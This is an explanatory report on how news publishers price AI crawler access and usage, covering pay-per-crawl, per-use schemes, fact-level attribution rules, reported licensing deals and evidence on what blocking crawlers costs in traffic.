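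Large publishers have a similar problem. They negotiate licences without knowing how AI companies use their content, or how often, according to *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026), a commentary from the US think tank Brookings.

### Why a single price wastes revenue

Suppose 100 crawlers request two of the newspaper's articles. Each crawler's operator would pay up to 1 cent for article A, the investigation, and up to 0.2 cents for article B, a report on a road closure.

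| Price of A | Price of B | Fetches sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 1 cent | 100 | $1.00 |
| 0.2 cents | 0.2 cents | 200 | $0.40 |
| 1 cent | 0.2 cents | 200 | $1.20 |

The best single price is 1 cent, which earns $1.00 but sells no access to B. Separate prices earn $1.20, and the crawlers get both articles. The gain depends on how much the articles differ in value. If the crawlers would pay 0.9 cents for B, a single price of 0.9 cents earns $1.80 and separate prices earn $1.90, so setting separate prices may not be worth the trouble.

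The newspaper can find these prices only by experimenting, and if it sets a price too high, it may lose citations as well as sales. According to Search Engine Journal's *Charging AI Bots Decides Which Agents Can Still Cite You*, no public study has shown how many citations a site loses by charging a particular bot. The article recommends first charging one bot on one part of the site, then monitoring that bot's crawling and the site's presence in AI answers.

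### Starting from the value of a visit

Most publishers know roughly what a human visit earns them, and TollBit advises them to use that as a benchmark when pricing AI access. TollBit's *Create and Activate Rates* suggests revenue per thousand page views as a guide to the price of a licence to summarise an article once. For a licence to display the whole article, it suggests the fees that other outlets pay to republish the publisher's work.

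AI companies object to paying the full value of a human visit each time they access a page. Toshit Panigrahi, TollBit's co-founder, explained why in *Sign or Sue?* (2025), an interview for the digital publishing company Twipe. A person who searches for something clicks one or two links, but an AI system may read 10, 20 or 100 pages to write one answer. If a visit is worth one cent and the system reads ten articles, the AI company would pay ten cents at full value for an answer that replaced perhaps one visit. TollBit therefore starts with the value of a human visit and applies a discount.

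This benchmark may not last. *Market Design for AI* (2026) points out that content is fairly easy to price when people already buy it, but harder once AI is its main market. If most of the newspaper's readers moved to chatbots, its revenue per visit would become a worse measure of what its articles were worth.

A publisher can adjust its starting price by hand. TollBit lets it set different prices for particular pages, keywords and sections, so the newspaper could charge more for business news than for sport. But its staff would have to guess which articles AI companies value.

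### How the LM Tree learns prices

Archer, Ghili and Haghpanah (2026), in *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI*, propose a way to replace the guessing. Their LM Tree uses a language model to sort articles into groups and learns a price for each group, using only the articles' text, a few broad categories and the record of which offers crawlers accepted. The newspaper would use it like this:

1. **Try several prices.** The newspaper takes a broad category, such as long features, and offers its articles at widely spaced prices. It multiplies each price by the share of requests that end in a purchase. If 80% of crawlers buy at 0.3 cents and 30% buy at 1 cent, the lower price earns 0.24 cents per request and the higher one earns 0.3 cents.
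2. **Look for a difference.** A language model reads some articles that sold at high prices and some that sold at low ones, then suggests what distinguishes them. It might notice that the expensive ones name a company facing legal action.
3. **Split the category.** The language model checks every article in the category for that feature, and the newspaper divides the category in two.
4. **Test the split.** The newspaper tries prices again in each half, using new requests. It keeps the split only if the halves turn out to have different best prices.
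5. **Repeat.** Each half goes through the same process until the model finds no useful split or the tree reaches a depth set in advance.

The second step is difficult because valuable articles sell at low prices as well as high ones, so the low-price sample may include good articles that the newspaper happened to offer cheaply. The fourth step guards against features that stand out in the text but don't affect what crawlers will pay. By the end, every article has a price, so the server can quote it immediately without running a language model.

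### A test on a German technology site

Archer and colleagues tested the method on 8,939 articles from HardwareLuxx, a German technology publisher, with 80,451 simulated buyer queries. They used 7,210 of the articles to learn prices for each pricing method, then applied those prices unchanged to the other 1,729.

| Method | Prices it learned | Test revenue |
|---|---|---|
| One price | 5.5 cents | $160 |
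| Two categories | 26.3 cents for reviews, 2.8 cents for news | $179 |
| Eight categories | 26.3 cents for hardware reviews, 3.0 to 4.5 cents for other reviews, 2.8 cents for news | $189 |
| LM Tree | 14.8 or 8.1 cents for reviews, 2.3 or 1.9 cents for news | $264 |

The LM Tree earned 65% more than charging a single price and 40% more than pricing by the publisher's own eight categories. It set higher prices for reviews that mentioned a high-end graphics card and for news about products worth at least $1,000. The publisher's categories didn't capture these differences, and all four of the publisher's news categories ended up with the same price.

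A publisher can lose much of its potential revenue by charging a single price. Revenue of $160 at 5.5 cents implies about 2,900 sales from 15,561 test queries, so more than four in five simulated buyers bought nothing. The LM Tree also earned less than the roughly $550 that the test would have produced if every buyer had paid the most it was willing to pay.

Some of the LM Tree's advantage may come from a better search for prices rather than better groups. It charged 14.8 and 8.1 cents for reviews, both well below the 26.3 cents that the two-category method chose. The best common price for two groups normally lies between their separate best prices, so 26.3 cents was probably too high. The LM Tree searches again around its earlier price after each split, so it can correct such a mistake. A fairer comparison would have given the simpler methods a second search too.

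The buyers are the larger uncertainty, because HardwareLuxx wasn't charging any crawlers. Archer and colleagues assumed that a buyer would pay $0.004 for each time AI crawlers had viewed the article, so an article with 15 views was worth about 6 cents per purchase. They chose this rate to make the typical article worth 2 cents. The dollar amounts therefore don't show what a publisher would earn, though the percentage gains don't depend on the rate in the same way.

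Archer and colleagues argue that crawlers go most often to the pages that are most useful to them. This is plausible, but those visits were free, and crawlers often return to pages that haven't changed. Huawei's PetalBot made about two-thirds of the requests from the five crawlers the paper lists, so the assumed values may partly reflect one company's crawling schedule. Archer and colleagues also argue that the test needs only a realistic pattern of values, in which values differ widely within each category and a model can detect those differences from the text. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it doesn't establish that a real publisher would gain 65%.

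The simulated buyers also accepted any price below their maximum. A large AI company that knew the newspaper was experimenting could refuse high prices for a while to teach the system to charge less.

News would probably be harder to price than technology reviews. A review of a graphics card may stay useful for a year, but a report that the water company has missed a deadline can lose much of its value in a day. The test presented queries in random order, so it didn't measure how well the LM Tree would follow such changes. It also used 64,890 queries for learning. If paying crawlers made 20,000 requests a month, the newspaper would need more than three months to collect that many, and most of the articles would be old by then. A small paper would do better to start with two or three groups chosen by hand.

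### Different prices for different buyers

The LM Tree sets prices by article, but crawlers also differ in which articles they request. On HardwareLuxx, GPTBot sent 85% of its requests to short news items, while OpenAI's other crawler, OAI-SearchBot, sent 73% to reviews. Archer and colleagues suggest extending the method to set prices by both article and crawler. TollBit and AWS allow such prices, but Cloudflare doesn't.

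Some publishers already treat AI companies differently from one another. For *The AI Licensing Market Is Visible in HTTP Status Codes*, Lane (2026) requested pages from 185 media sites while posing as various companies' crawlers. Of the 153 sites that gave usable results, 17.0% asked at least one company for payment, and 11.8% asked some companies but not others. *The Atlantic*, for example, sent the page to a visitor posing as OpenAI's crawler but a 402 (Payment Required) response to one posing as Anthropic's.

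Lane thinks these differences mainly show which companies have signed deals, but warns that some of the missing deals may be under negotiation or awaiting renewal. If Lane is right, most of these publishers charge companies under contract nothing per fetch and post a price for the rest. Sites that check a crawler's signature or address might also treat the real crawlers differently from Lane's imitations.

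### When several outlets have the story

An AI company can often get the same news from more than one outlet. Suppose the newspaper and a local radio station both report that the water company has paid its fine, and either report is worth 1 cent to the AI company. If the newspaper charges 1 cent, the station can win the sale by charging 0.9 cents, and the newspaper can then drop its price to 0.8 cents. Because supplying another copy costs almost nothing, they can keep undercutting each other until the price is close to zero.

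*AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization* (2026) derives the general rule in a model of content producers competing on price. Each producer can charge a buyer only the difference in value between its information and the buyer's best alternative. If the alternative is better, the producer can't sell even at a price of zero. The buyers in the model are people, but the same reasoning applies to crawlers. If the newspaper's account is worth 1 cent to an AI company and the station's is worth 0.8 cents, the newspaper can charge 0.2 cents, even though the company would have paid the full cent if the station had missed the story.

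Many of the alternatives are free. Lane found that 52.3% of the measurable outlets let in every AI company tested without charge. According to Godberry Studios, Cloudflare also lets verified crawlers download a list of charging sites with their prices. An AI company can therefore compare prices across many newspapers, while each newspaper may know only its own.

The newspaper has the most control over price when its reporting is exclusive. If only it has the water company's internal documents, a crawler can't get them elsewhere. Panigrahi says that local news and specialist trade publications command a premium because they are hard to replace, and that a paywall, a strong brand and freshness also raise the price (Tobitt, 2026, *Publishers urged to embrace future where bot readers provide majority of revenue*). But the facts stop being exclusive as soon as another outlet repeats them, which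 copyright allows. The newspaper can then charge only for what other outlets left out, such as the documents themselves.

When a newspaper has a story first but other outlets will have it by evening, it makes sense to charge more at the start and lower the price as they catch up. TollBit can do this automatically, for example by setting a higher price for the first 24 hours. It can also block AI companies from an article for that period, so that people who want to read it have to visit the site. A high opening price carries some risk, because an AI company that won't pay it may find a free rewrite an hour later and never come back.

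For widely copied reporting, the newspaper can expect very little. Panigrahi gives the example of ten publishers with articles about Donald Trump, when a bot might need only four or five of them. Even if an AI system bought four to compare them, the other six publishers would have a reason to cut their prices. Much of a regional paper's national news comes from agencies and appears on many other sites, and the paper may not have the right to license those stories.

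A crawler may not be able to tell original reporting from a copy before it pays. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) calls the underlying problem the "verification paradox": a buyer can't judge data without examining it, but examining it lets the buyer copy it. An AI company that sees two similar headlines, the newspaper's at 1 cent and a rewrite at 0.1 cents, may well choose the rewrite. A trusted name helps the newspaper here, but the LM Tree would help less, because its language model is given only the publisher's own articles. It could detect that crawlers had stopped buying a story, but not that a competitor was giving away the same facts.

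### Published prices

Publishers have disclosed very little about what they charge per access. Lane found sites asking for payment but gives no prices, and TollBit says the terms of private deals are never public. Most of the available figures are examples from the sellers' documentation. TollBit reported real prices that scraping services charge, but that money goes to the scrapers rather than to publishers.

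| Source of the figure | Price per page or use | Status |
|---|---|---|
| TollBit, general and sports pages | 0.1 and 0.5 cents | Example |
| TollBit, grounding an answer | 0.5 cents | Example |
| TollBit, sample page | 2 cents | Example |
| Cloudflare, sample 402 response | 1 cent | Example |
| Scraping services | Up to 2.25 cents | Real price, with nothing for the publisher |

Sources disagree about the lowest price Cloudflare accepts. The industry guide that Rijo summarised gives $0.001, but Godberry Studios and Clutch, a business directory, both give $0.01. If the minimum is $0.01, Cloudflare would reject the newspaper's price of $0.004, and the paper would have to charge at least two and a half times as much.

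Real prices per item are easier to find for training licences. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report $5,000 per HarperCollins book and $1 to $4 per minute of video. At $0.004 per fetch, the newspaper would need 1.25 million paid fetches to earn $5,000. But a book is much longer than an article, and the HarperCollins licence allows training, which TollBit's standard licences forbid.

The examples in the table aren't directly comparable either. TollBit's standard summary licence covers a single use, so an AI company that drew on the investigation for a thousand answers would owe a thousand payments. Cloudflare would charge only for the fetch. A price of half a cent on TollBit could therefore earn the newspaper far more than one cent on Cloudflare. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a web payment standard, interprets the shift from charging per crawl to charging per use as a sign that the market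 hasn't settled on what to charge for.

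## Paying for use in answers instead of for each fetch

A publisher's server can easily count fetches, but the count is a poor guide to how much an AI company gains from an article. Suppose a search crawler fetches the regional newspaper's investigation of the water company once, for $0.004, and the AI company then uses its stored copy in 5,000 answers. The newspaper earns less than a ten-thousandth of a cent per answer. If the same crawler fetches an old bus timetable every day, the newspaper earns 12 cents a month from a page that may never appear in an answer.

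A fee per fetch rewards AI companies for fetching less. They can keep copies for longer or share one copy among several products. Some of this would prevent needless fetching, since more than half of the crawling by well-behaved bots is of unchanged pages, according to Cloudflare's July 2026 figures. But an AI company that saved money by keeping last week's copy of a news story might tell people that a water company's fine was still unpaid after it had been paid.

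Two of Cloudflare's projects conflicted. It charged for crawling, and in July it began a research programme, which Conroy describes, to tell AI search companies when pages have really changed. Suppose the newspaper sells 20,000 fetches a month for $80, and half are of unchanged pages. If the programme worked perfectly, the paper's income would fall to $40, although its articles would be no less useful. Under pay per use, the paper would lose nothing when a crawler skipped an unchanged page.

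However, pay per use leaves out much of what AI systems read. Pachal cites research by the marketing company AirOps on more than 548,000 pages, which found that only about 15% of what ChatGPT retrieves reaches its final answers. If the newspaper had charged 0.4 cents for every retrieval and could now charge for only 15% of them, it would need about 2.7 cents per use to earn the same amount. The other 85% also has value. Another study that Pachal cites, of 1.4 million prompts, found that ChatGPT relies heavily on Reddit to understand topics but rarely credits it.

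The best unit to charge for may depend on the buyer. Pachal points out that a company whose app is answering one question wants to pay only for what the app uses, whereas a company building a search index benefits from having as many pages as possible. Some data brokers crawl the web and sell access to what they collect. Exa, for example, charges $1 per 1,000 pages of full text. A publisher could reasonably charge such a broker for collecting or delivering its pages, even if no answer ever cites them.

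### How four schemes decide what they owe

Publishers set the price under Pay Per Crawl, but AI companies bring their own payment models under Pay Per Use, which Cloudflare began moving to in July 2026. PPC Land notes that Cloudflare disclosed no prices for its two launch partners, Ceramic.ai and You.com. Publishers may get back some control over price. A Cloudflare executive told Pachal that the company was working towards a system that notifies a publisher when a buyer wants its content and lets the publisher accept, decline or negotiate.

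**Ceramic** pays a publisher when its content appears in Ceramic's search results, whether or not an AI agent then uses it in an answer. If an agent looking into the water company's fine received the newspaper's article among several results but wrote its answer from another one, the newspaper would still earn a payment. Conroy expects agents to search dozens of times to answer a single question, so one question could trigger several payments. Ceramic counts the appearances itself and gives publishers a report of the top queries that led to their content, the page and snippet shown, and their average ranking. The newspaper could repeat one of those queries to see whether its article appears, but it couldn't detect appearances that Ceramic had failed to report.

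Microsoft launched its Publisher Content Marketplace in February 2026 with partners including the Associated Press and Condé Nast. AI companies use it to license content for grounding, on terms that publishers set. In *Building Toward a Sustainable Content Economy for the Agentic Web* (2026), Microsoft promises publishers both payment for "delivered value" and reports on how AI products use their content, but it doesn't define value. In Digiday's interview *Nikhil Kolar, vp Microsoft AI scales its 'click-to-sign' publisher AI content marketplace*, Kolar said that a sports score is worth little because the source hardly matters, but that a buyer may pay much more for a source it can't replace when a user faces an important decision. He also said that premium content had brought more clicks and citations, and more sessions in which users got what they wanted. Microsoft might use such measures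 to set payments, but it was still experimenting with prices and had negotiated separately with each publisher in the pilot.

Payment may also depend on the value of the question. In Digiday's *WTF is pay per ‘demonstrated’ value in AI content licensing?*, Paul Bannister of Raptive, an advertising company for publishers, says that a question about investments is worth more to an AI company than one about the most popular Pokémon. Charging more for valuable questions seems fair, but it makes bills harder to predict. Kolar wants prices to be consistent enough for buyers to know roughly what they will owe.

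**Google** pays publishers in its "AI contribution pilot" when their content "significantly" contributes to a response in Gemini, AI Overviews or AI Mode. Google decides what counts as significant. According to Davies and Guaglione, publishers see a monthly sum and some past figures in Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners, but Google doesn't show how it calculated them. If a publisher's payment fell by half, it couldn't tell whether Google had used fewer of its articles, valued them less or changed the formula. Google calls the scheme an early pilot for learning how to reward good content, but critics told Davies and Guaglione that it looked more like a "legal fig leaf". Publishers can leave at any time.

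The Internet Licensing Collective grew out of the group behind Really Simple Licensing. *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that it launched in November with more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms. Yahoo pays the collective a blanket fee for the content used by Scout, its AI answer engine. According to Guaglione (2026), writing for Digiday, the fee is a percentage of revenue that rises as revenue grows, so a new AI company can start by paying little. In April, WAN-IFRA's *RSL's AI use compensation plan for news* (2026) had listed a "per-use royalty model" among the three main parts of the collective's plan. Under Yahoo's licence, use determines how publishers divide the fee but doesn't directly determine how much Yahoo pays.

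Under the collective's rules, a publisher's payment depends on whether Scout retrieved an article, used it for grounding or displayed its content, and whether Scout credited the publisher. An article used to check a fact might earn less than detailed election results displayed with a credit to the Associated Press. Suppose a month's fee leaves $10,000 for publishers, and the collective awards one point for checking a fact and five for displaying and crediting content. If publishers collect a million points in total, each point is worth one cent. If Scout then uses everyone's content twice as much but the fee stays the same, each point is worth half a cent. The newspaper's income therefore depends on how much Scout uses other publishers' articles as well as its own.

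This arrangement has an advantage over a charge for each use, because Yahoo saves no money by citing fewer publishers. ProRata, an AI startup, has a similar model. It divides half of its revenue among publishers according to how often it uses their content in its answers, Digiday reports.

| Scheme | What earns a payment | Who measures it | What the publisher can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceramic, through Cloudflare | An appearance in Ceramic's search results | Ceramic | Top queries, pages, snippets and average ranking |
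| Microsoft's marketplace | "Delivered value" in grounding, undefined at launch | The AI products that use the content, reporting through the marketplace | Usage reports |
| Google's pilot | A "significant" contribution to an AI response | Google | A monthly total |
| Internet Licensing Collective | Use in Yahoo Scout, which earns a share of a blanket fee | Presumably Yahoo, with the collective applying its rules | The rules for dividing the fee |

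### Breaking answers into facts

Counting uses doesn't settle whom to pay when several outlets have reported the same fact. In October 2026, Mobius and colleagues, several of whom work at Microsoft, proposed a marketplace that pays for individual facts and comments instead of whole articles. It would work in four steps:

1. **Divide each article.** When a crawler finds a new article, a language model breaks it into short statements, which the paper calls "lego blocks". A news block records an event, such as the water company paying its fine. A commentary block records an opinion, a reaction or some context, and the system attaches it to the event it concerns.
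2. **Match statements across publishers.** The system combines blocks with the same meaning into one entry in an index, which lists every publisher that carried the statement and when. It compares comments together with their events, because "This decision was a mistake" could refer to almost anything.
3. **Write the answer.** A search engine finds relevant articles for a user's question, and the answering model receives their blocks instead of the full text. The model cites the code of each block it uses.
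4. **Look up the publishers.** The system finds each cited block in the index and credits the publishers listed there. The newspaper can earn money even if the search engine retrieved only another site's version of its story.

AI companies might like this system because it shortens the text their models have to process. In the paper's test, it cut prompt length by 54.4%, mainly because a fact that appeared in many articles went into the prompt only once. That figure doesn't account for the cost of building the index.

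### Three ways to divide the money

Mobius and colleagues compare three rules. "Equal" divides the value of each block among all the publishers that carried it. "Provenance" gives it all to whoever published the block first. "Completer" favours publishers whose material is essential to the answer.

Suppose an answer about the fine is worth one cent and uses two blocks, each worth half a cent under the first two rules. The newspaper was first to report that the water company had paid, and four national sites repeated it. A local radio station has the only interview with the company's chief executive, but didn't report the payment.

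| Rule | Newspaper | Each national site | Radio station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.10 cents | 0.10 cents | 0.50 cents |
| Provenance | 0.50 cents | Nothing | 0.50 cents |
| Completer | 0.03 cents | 0.03 cents | 0.83 cents |

The completer figures assume that the six outlets arrive in a random order and that the whole cent goes to the outlet whose arrival completes the answer. The radio station completes it unless it arrives first, which happens one time in six, so the station gets five-sixths of the cent on average. When the station arrives first, the next outlet completes the answer, so the other five share the remaining sixth. The newspaper gets very little because any of the four national sites could have supplied the same fact.

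All three rules follow from the same model of a reader who goes through the sources one by one. Each publisher earns what its material adds to the reader's satisfaction. If the reader has found a fraction *x* of the answer's blocks, satisfaction is *x*<sup>α</sup>, where α is at least 1. When α is 1, every new block adds the same amount. Averaging over random reading orders then gives the equal rule, and reading in order of publication gives provenance. As α grows, an incomplete answer is worth less, and averaging over random orders leads to the completer rule. Each rule is a version of the Shapley value, a standard method in game theory for paying participants according to what they add to a group.

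The model helps show what each rule rewards, but a marketplace still has to choose a rule. It could compromise by giving early publishers a larger share of the payment, but not all of it.

### What the test found about paying the first reporter

Mobius and colleagues tested the rules on 1,994 questions about the war between Iran and the United States that people asked a major search engine during one hour on 28 June 2026. The system gave 1,974 answers that cited at least one block, with an average of nearly 11 blocks each. The articles came from 1,375 publishers. Before calculating any payments, they classed 137 of these publishers as premium, meaning established outlets with substantial newsgathering operations.

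The headline average of 22.4 publishers reporting each cited news fact covers both news and commentary. The average was 35.1 publishers for cited news blocks alone and 5.6 for commentary blocks. If 35 publishers shared a fact's value equally, the one that reported it first would get less than 3%.

| Result | Equal | Provenance | Completer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of money going to premium publishers | 41.9% | 46.3% to 49.6% | 49.6% |
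| Share going to the 50 highest earners | 50.1% | 68.5% | 63.9% |
| Contributing publishers that earned nothing | 0% | 34.6% | 12.3% |

Paying the first reporter moderately increased premium publishers' combined share of the money, but it made a large difference to some of them. One publisher's share rose from 0.62% of the total under equal division to 4.70% when the first reporter was paid. Equal division also favoured opinion over reporting. Under it, premium publishers received 47.7% of the money for commentary but only 38.0% of the money for news, because other outlets copied their facts more than their comments. Equal division would therefore give a newspaper some reason to hire a columnist instead of an investigative reporter.

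Provenance corrects much of this, but a system can't always tell who published first. Only 33.3% of the premium publishers' pages and 58.4% of the others had an exact publication time. Many had only a date, which the crawler recorded as midnight. One specialised information site rose from 95th place under the equal rule to 4th under provenance, probably because its recorded times were too early. The range in the table comes from four ways of handling missing times.

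Even accurate times show only who published first. If the newspaper spent six months on its investigation and another outlet, working independently, published the same fact an hour earlier, the newspaper would get nothing for that fact. The rule would also leave about a third of contributing publishers unpaid, so they would have little reason to join. And since the index records what outlets reported, whether or not it was true, the rule could reward an outlet for publishing a claim before verifying it.

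The regional newspaper would probably do better than these averages. Mobius and colleagues chose a war because many outlets were covering it at once, whereas only two or three might cover a local water company. If the newspaper and one other outlet were the only ones to report a fact, the equal rule would give the newspaper half of that fact's value. The choice of rule would matter more once the national press picked up the story.

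An AI company can't apply provenance properly if it looks only at the pages it retrieved for an answer. Within those pages, the average cited block had 1.23 publishers, and premium publishers received almost the same share under every rule. The system needs an index of the news as a whole to detect that a retrieved article repeats someone else's report. Google and Microsoft already crawl much of the web, but a small AI company would probably have to buy access to an index.

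The test covered one news event and divided a hypothetical sum of money, so it can't show whether the newspaper's share would pay for any reporting or how publishers would change their work to earn more.

### Training leaves no citation

When a model answers from its training, it retrieves no page and may cite no source, so there is no use to count. Brookings argues that paying only for retrieval treats publishers' contribution to the underlying model as a donation. It says retrieval would be useless without a model that could turn the retrieved pages into a good answer, and that publishers' work helped build that model.

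That is a good reason to consider payment for training, but it doesn't show how to calculate a payment for each answer. Researchers have used Shapley values to estimate what training data is worth, as Mobius and colleagues note, but they rely on approximations because exact calculations take too much computing power. One newspaper article is also a tiny part of a model's training data, so its contribution to a particular sentence about the fine would usually be too small to measure reliably.

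A publisher can charge for training more easily when the crawler collects the page, or through a flat licence, than when an answer uses the content. The newspaper would therefore benefit from keeping a price per fetch for training crawlers, even if it adopts pay per use for search. Letting training crawlers in for free and waiting for citations would give up its clearest opportunity to charge them.

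### The company that pays also keeps the count

The newspaper can't tell from its own logs how many answers used a stored copy of the investigation. The AI company knows the number, but if it is charged for each use, it pays less by reporting fewer. The newspaper can ask a chatbot questions and note when its articles appear, but it can't determine the total across millions of conversations from a few hundred test questions.

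A vague definition of use causes a similar problem. Google could report every figure honestly and still pay less by raising the threshold for a significant contribution. *WTF is pay per ‘demonstrated’ value in AI content licensing?* leaves open whether publishers or AI companies will define value, and whether publishers will get enough data to understand their payments.

Mobius and colleagues suggest letting publishers inspect the index. The newspaper could then see which facts the system had found in its articles, which other outlets had reported them, and when each had published. It could correct a wrong date or show that the system had confused two stories. This would help it check how the marketplace divided the money, but it would still need separate evidence of how often answers cited each fact. An independent auditor could get that evidence from the AI company's logs without giving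 publishers access to users' questions.

The collective's blanket fee reduces Yahoo's incentive to undercount, since Yahoo owes the same total however much of the newspaper's work Scout uses. The newspaper still needs an accurate count to get its proper share, and the collective must be able to check the revenue the fee depends on. Doug Leeds, a co-founder, promised "clear, incentive-aligned allocation rules", but these will help publishers only if the figures used to apply them are reliable.

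### Publishers and AI companies can game citations

Companies already work to get their pages into AI answers. HubSpot, which makes marketing software, launched a $50-a-month tool for this in April 2026, according to PPC Land. Payment for use would give publishers another reason to try. If Ceramic's reports showed that people were asking about the water company's fine, a site could publish 20 thin pages answering slightly different versions of the question. It could also use software to ask those questions repeatedly, much as fraudsters generate false clicks on advertisements.

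Publishers could abuse each of the three payment rules in a different way. Equal division rewards sites for rewriting as many facts from other outlets as possible. If a system gave equal weight to articles instead of publishers, a site could earn more by repeating the same fact in several articles. The provenance rule rewards sites for giving a false publication time. The completer rule rewards sites for wording a common fact so strangely that the system fails to match it with other reports, which is one reason Mobius and colleagues consider that rule less robust.

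They also tested the effect of errors by deliberately splitting matching blocks and merging different ones, at rates of up to 20%. The gap between premium publishers' shares under provenance and equal division hardly changed, staying between 7.62 and 8.12 percentage points. This is encouraging about ordinary errors by the language model, but it is weaker evidence about fraud, because a dishonest publisher would concentrate on whichever errors earned it the most money.

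AI companies can manipulate citations too. A company can have its system confirm a fact in a newspaper's article, then cite only a free site that has the same fact. If companies had to pay only for the sources they cite, the newspaper would lose both the payment and the link, even though its reporting helped produce the answer.

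## Who pays, how much, and what bargaining power publishers have

Most of the money that AI companies have reportedly paid news publishers has come through flat licences. Google and Yahoo have also agreed to pay some publishers by use, but neither has disclosed an amount. No major AI company has publicly confirmed paying news publishers for each fetch.

### Flat licences

| Buyer | Publisher | Year | Reported value |
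|---|---|---|---|
| Google | *The New York Times* | 2023 | About $100 million over three years |
| OpenAI | News Corp | 2024 | More than $250 million over five years |
| OpenAI | Dotdash Meredith, now People Inc. | 2024 | $16 million a year |
| Amazon | *The New York Times* | 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year |
| Meta | News Corp | 2026 | Up to $50 million a year for three years |
| OpenAI | Bennett, Coleman and Co, publisher of *The Times of India* | 2026 | About $5 million a year |
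| OpenAI | Indian Express Group | 2026 | About $3 million a year |

Most of these figures come from press reports, not from the companies. The Media Copilot gives the total for Google's deal, which also covered distribution and subscriptions, so only part of that total can count as payment for AI. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list the People Inc. sum, and Davies reports Meta's. Tobitt's round-up *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (2026) includes the estimates for India. *The Wall Street Journal* reported Amazon's payments.

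News Corp could receive about $100 million a year from OpenAI and Meta together, a little over 1% of its revenue. OpenAI pays partly in credits for its own technology, so the cash total is lower. But licensing costs a publisher very little. The analyst Rob Kelly told The Media Copilot that $50 million a year could exceed the profit of most of News Corp's publications.

Meta signed seven multi-year deals in December 2025, with publishers including CNN, Fox News and People Inc. A People Inc. executive called its agreement "all-you-can-eat". The company's accounts don't show how much Meta pays. People Inc. reported $52.7 million in "licensing and other" revenue for the third quarter of 2026, and says that Meta and Apple News both contributed significantly.

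Anthropic held out against paying publishers longer than its main competitors, arguing that fair use covered its crawling. It first paid a news publisher, the Associated Press, in November 2026, according to *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026). The deal let Claude show the agency's live US midterm results on election night, with credit. The two sides disclosed neither the price nor the length of the agreement, according to IT之家's *被网站“断粮”，Anthropic首次掏钱买新闻内容授权* (2026), a Chinese summary of *Adweek*'s reporting. In December the agency announced another commercial agreement, with Apple, in *AP news is now available through Siri AI* (Associated Press, 2026).

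### Payments by use and per fetch

Davies and Guaglione report that Google had approached at least dozens of publishers about its AI contribution pilot by September, and that the scheme appealed more to small and mid-sized publishers than to large ones. In October, Google acknowledged that it pays some news publishers for content it uses to develop AI features, according to MediaPost's *Google Pays News Publishers For Content, Expands AI Pilot* (2026). Doug Leeds, co-founder of the Internet Licensing Collective, wouldn't tell Guaglione how much Yahoo was paying.

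A promised share of revenue can also amount to very little. ProRata promised publishers half of its revenue, but in September Kelly said that, as far as he knew, they hadn't received any money yet.

Most available figures on payments per fetch count requests for payment. TollBit's *Monetize AI companies that scrape your website for free* says TollBit directed more than 2.6 billion AI bots to its paywall in the first half of 2026, but gives no revenue. If every visit had led to a purchase at the regional newspaper's price of $0.004, publishers would have earned $10.4 million, or $1,300 each over six months if shared equally among the 8,000 publishers in TollBit's marketplace. The real figure is probably far lower, since a bot can leave without paying.

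Cloudflare said in August 2025 that its customers were sending more than a billion HTTP 402 responses a day. A billion sales at $0.004 each would bring in $4 million a day, but these responses can't be counted as sales. Cloudflare charges only for pages it delivers, and some 402 responses give a licensing contact instead of a price.

Publishers have disclosed almost nothing about what their bot paywalls earn. The best indication comes from TollBit's co-founder Olivia Joslin, who has a commercial incentive to be optimistic. She told Tobitt in April 2026 that AI visitors would become publishers' main source of revenue, but that the money flowing through TollBit was "not going to make their year".

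### What each side loses without a deal

Suppose the regional newspaper's articles help an AI company earn $10,000 a year. If the newspaper refused access, the company could still earn $9,000 of that by using the local radio station's reports and the council's website. The company therefore shouldn't pay more than $1,000 a year for a licence. If giving the company access would cost the newspaper $400 a year in lost visits, the newspaper shouldn't accept less than that. A fee of $700 would leave each of them $300 better off than with no deal.

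If the company can get the same articles through a scraping firm for almost nothing, it loses little without a deal and has no reason to offer even $400. A credible lawsuit can make refusing more expensive. The Brazilian newspaper *Folha*, for example, settled its case against OpenAI by signing an agreement.

The Associated Press had a strong bargaining position before the midterms because it runs its own count of American votes, and few other organisations could have supplied live results for the whole country. Claude also answered questions about current events poorly because it lacked publishers' latest content, and some publishers had blocked Anthropic's crawlers to force the company to negotiate. Those blocks may have helped the AP, but the election alone gave Anthropic a good reason to buy from it.

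Most publishers are easier to replace. Madhav Chinnappa, a former Google executive, told the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford University, that OpenAI appeared to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. Once OpenAI has licensed the biggest national newspaper, a second one that covers the same events adds much less. OpenAI made an exception in India, where it signed deals with the two largest newspaper groups, but it is unlikely to offer a regional newspaper a deal next.

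### What blocking costs a publisher

A publisher that blocks AI crawlers may also lose readers. Zhao and Berman tried to measure the loss in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (revised 16 April 2026). They studied 30 large news sites, including CNN, the BBC and *The New York Times*, and found that 24 had used robots.txt to disallow at least one AI crawler. Most of those blocks began in the second half of 2023.

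The study used a method called difference-in-differences. It measured how weekly visits to each site changed after the site blocked, then subtracted the change over the same weeks at sites that hadn't blocked yet or never did. This removes changes that affected all the sites, such as a quiet month for news. The method works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without blocking.

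They repeated the comparison with three sources of traffic data. The table converts their estimates for the six weeks after blocking into percentages.

| Data | What it covers | Change in weekly visits | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb | Estimated total visits | −7.1% | −13.2% to −0.7% |
| Semrush | Estimated visits, with some bots filtered out | −6.7% | −13.5% to +0.7% |
| Comscore | Desktop browsing by a panel of US households | −6.3% | −13.9% to +2.1% |

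Only the estimate for total visits clearly excludes zero. The Comscore figure, the best guide to human readers, is similar in size, but the data are also consistent with no loss or a small gain. Two other statistical methods put the fall in human visits at 1.8% and 6.3%, and only the larger estimate excludes zero. The April version therefore still calls the effect on human traffic imprecise. Weekly visits were about 7% lower after blocking; they did not keep falling by 7% every week, as the phrase "7% weekly fall", which people sometimes use for this result, suggests.

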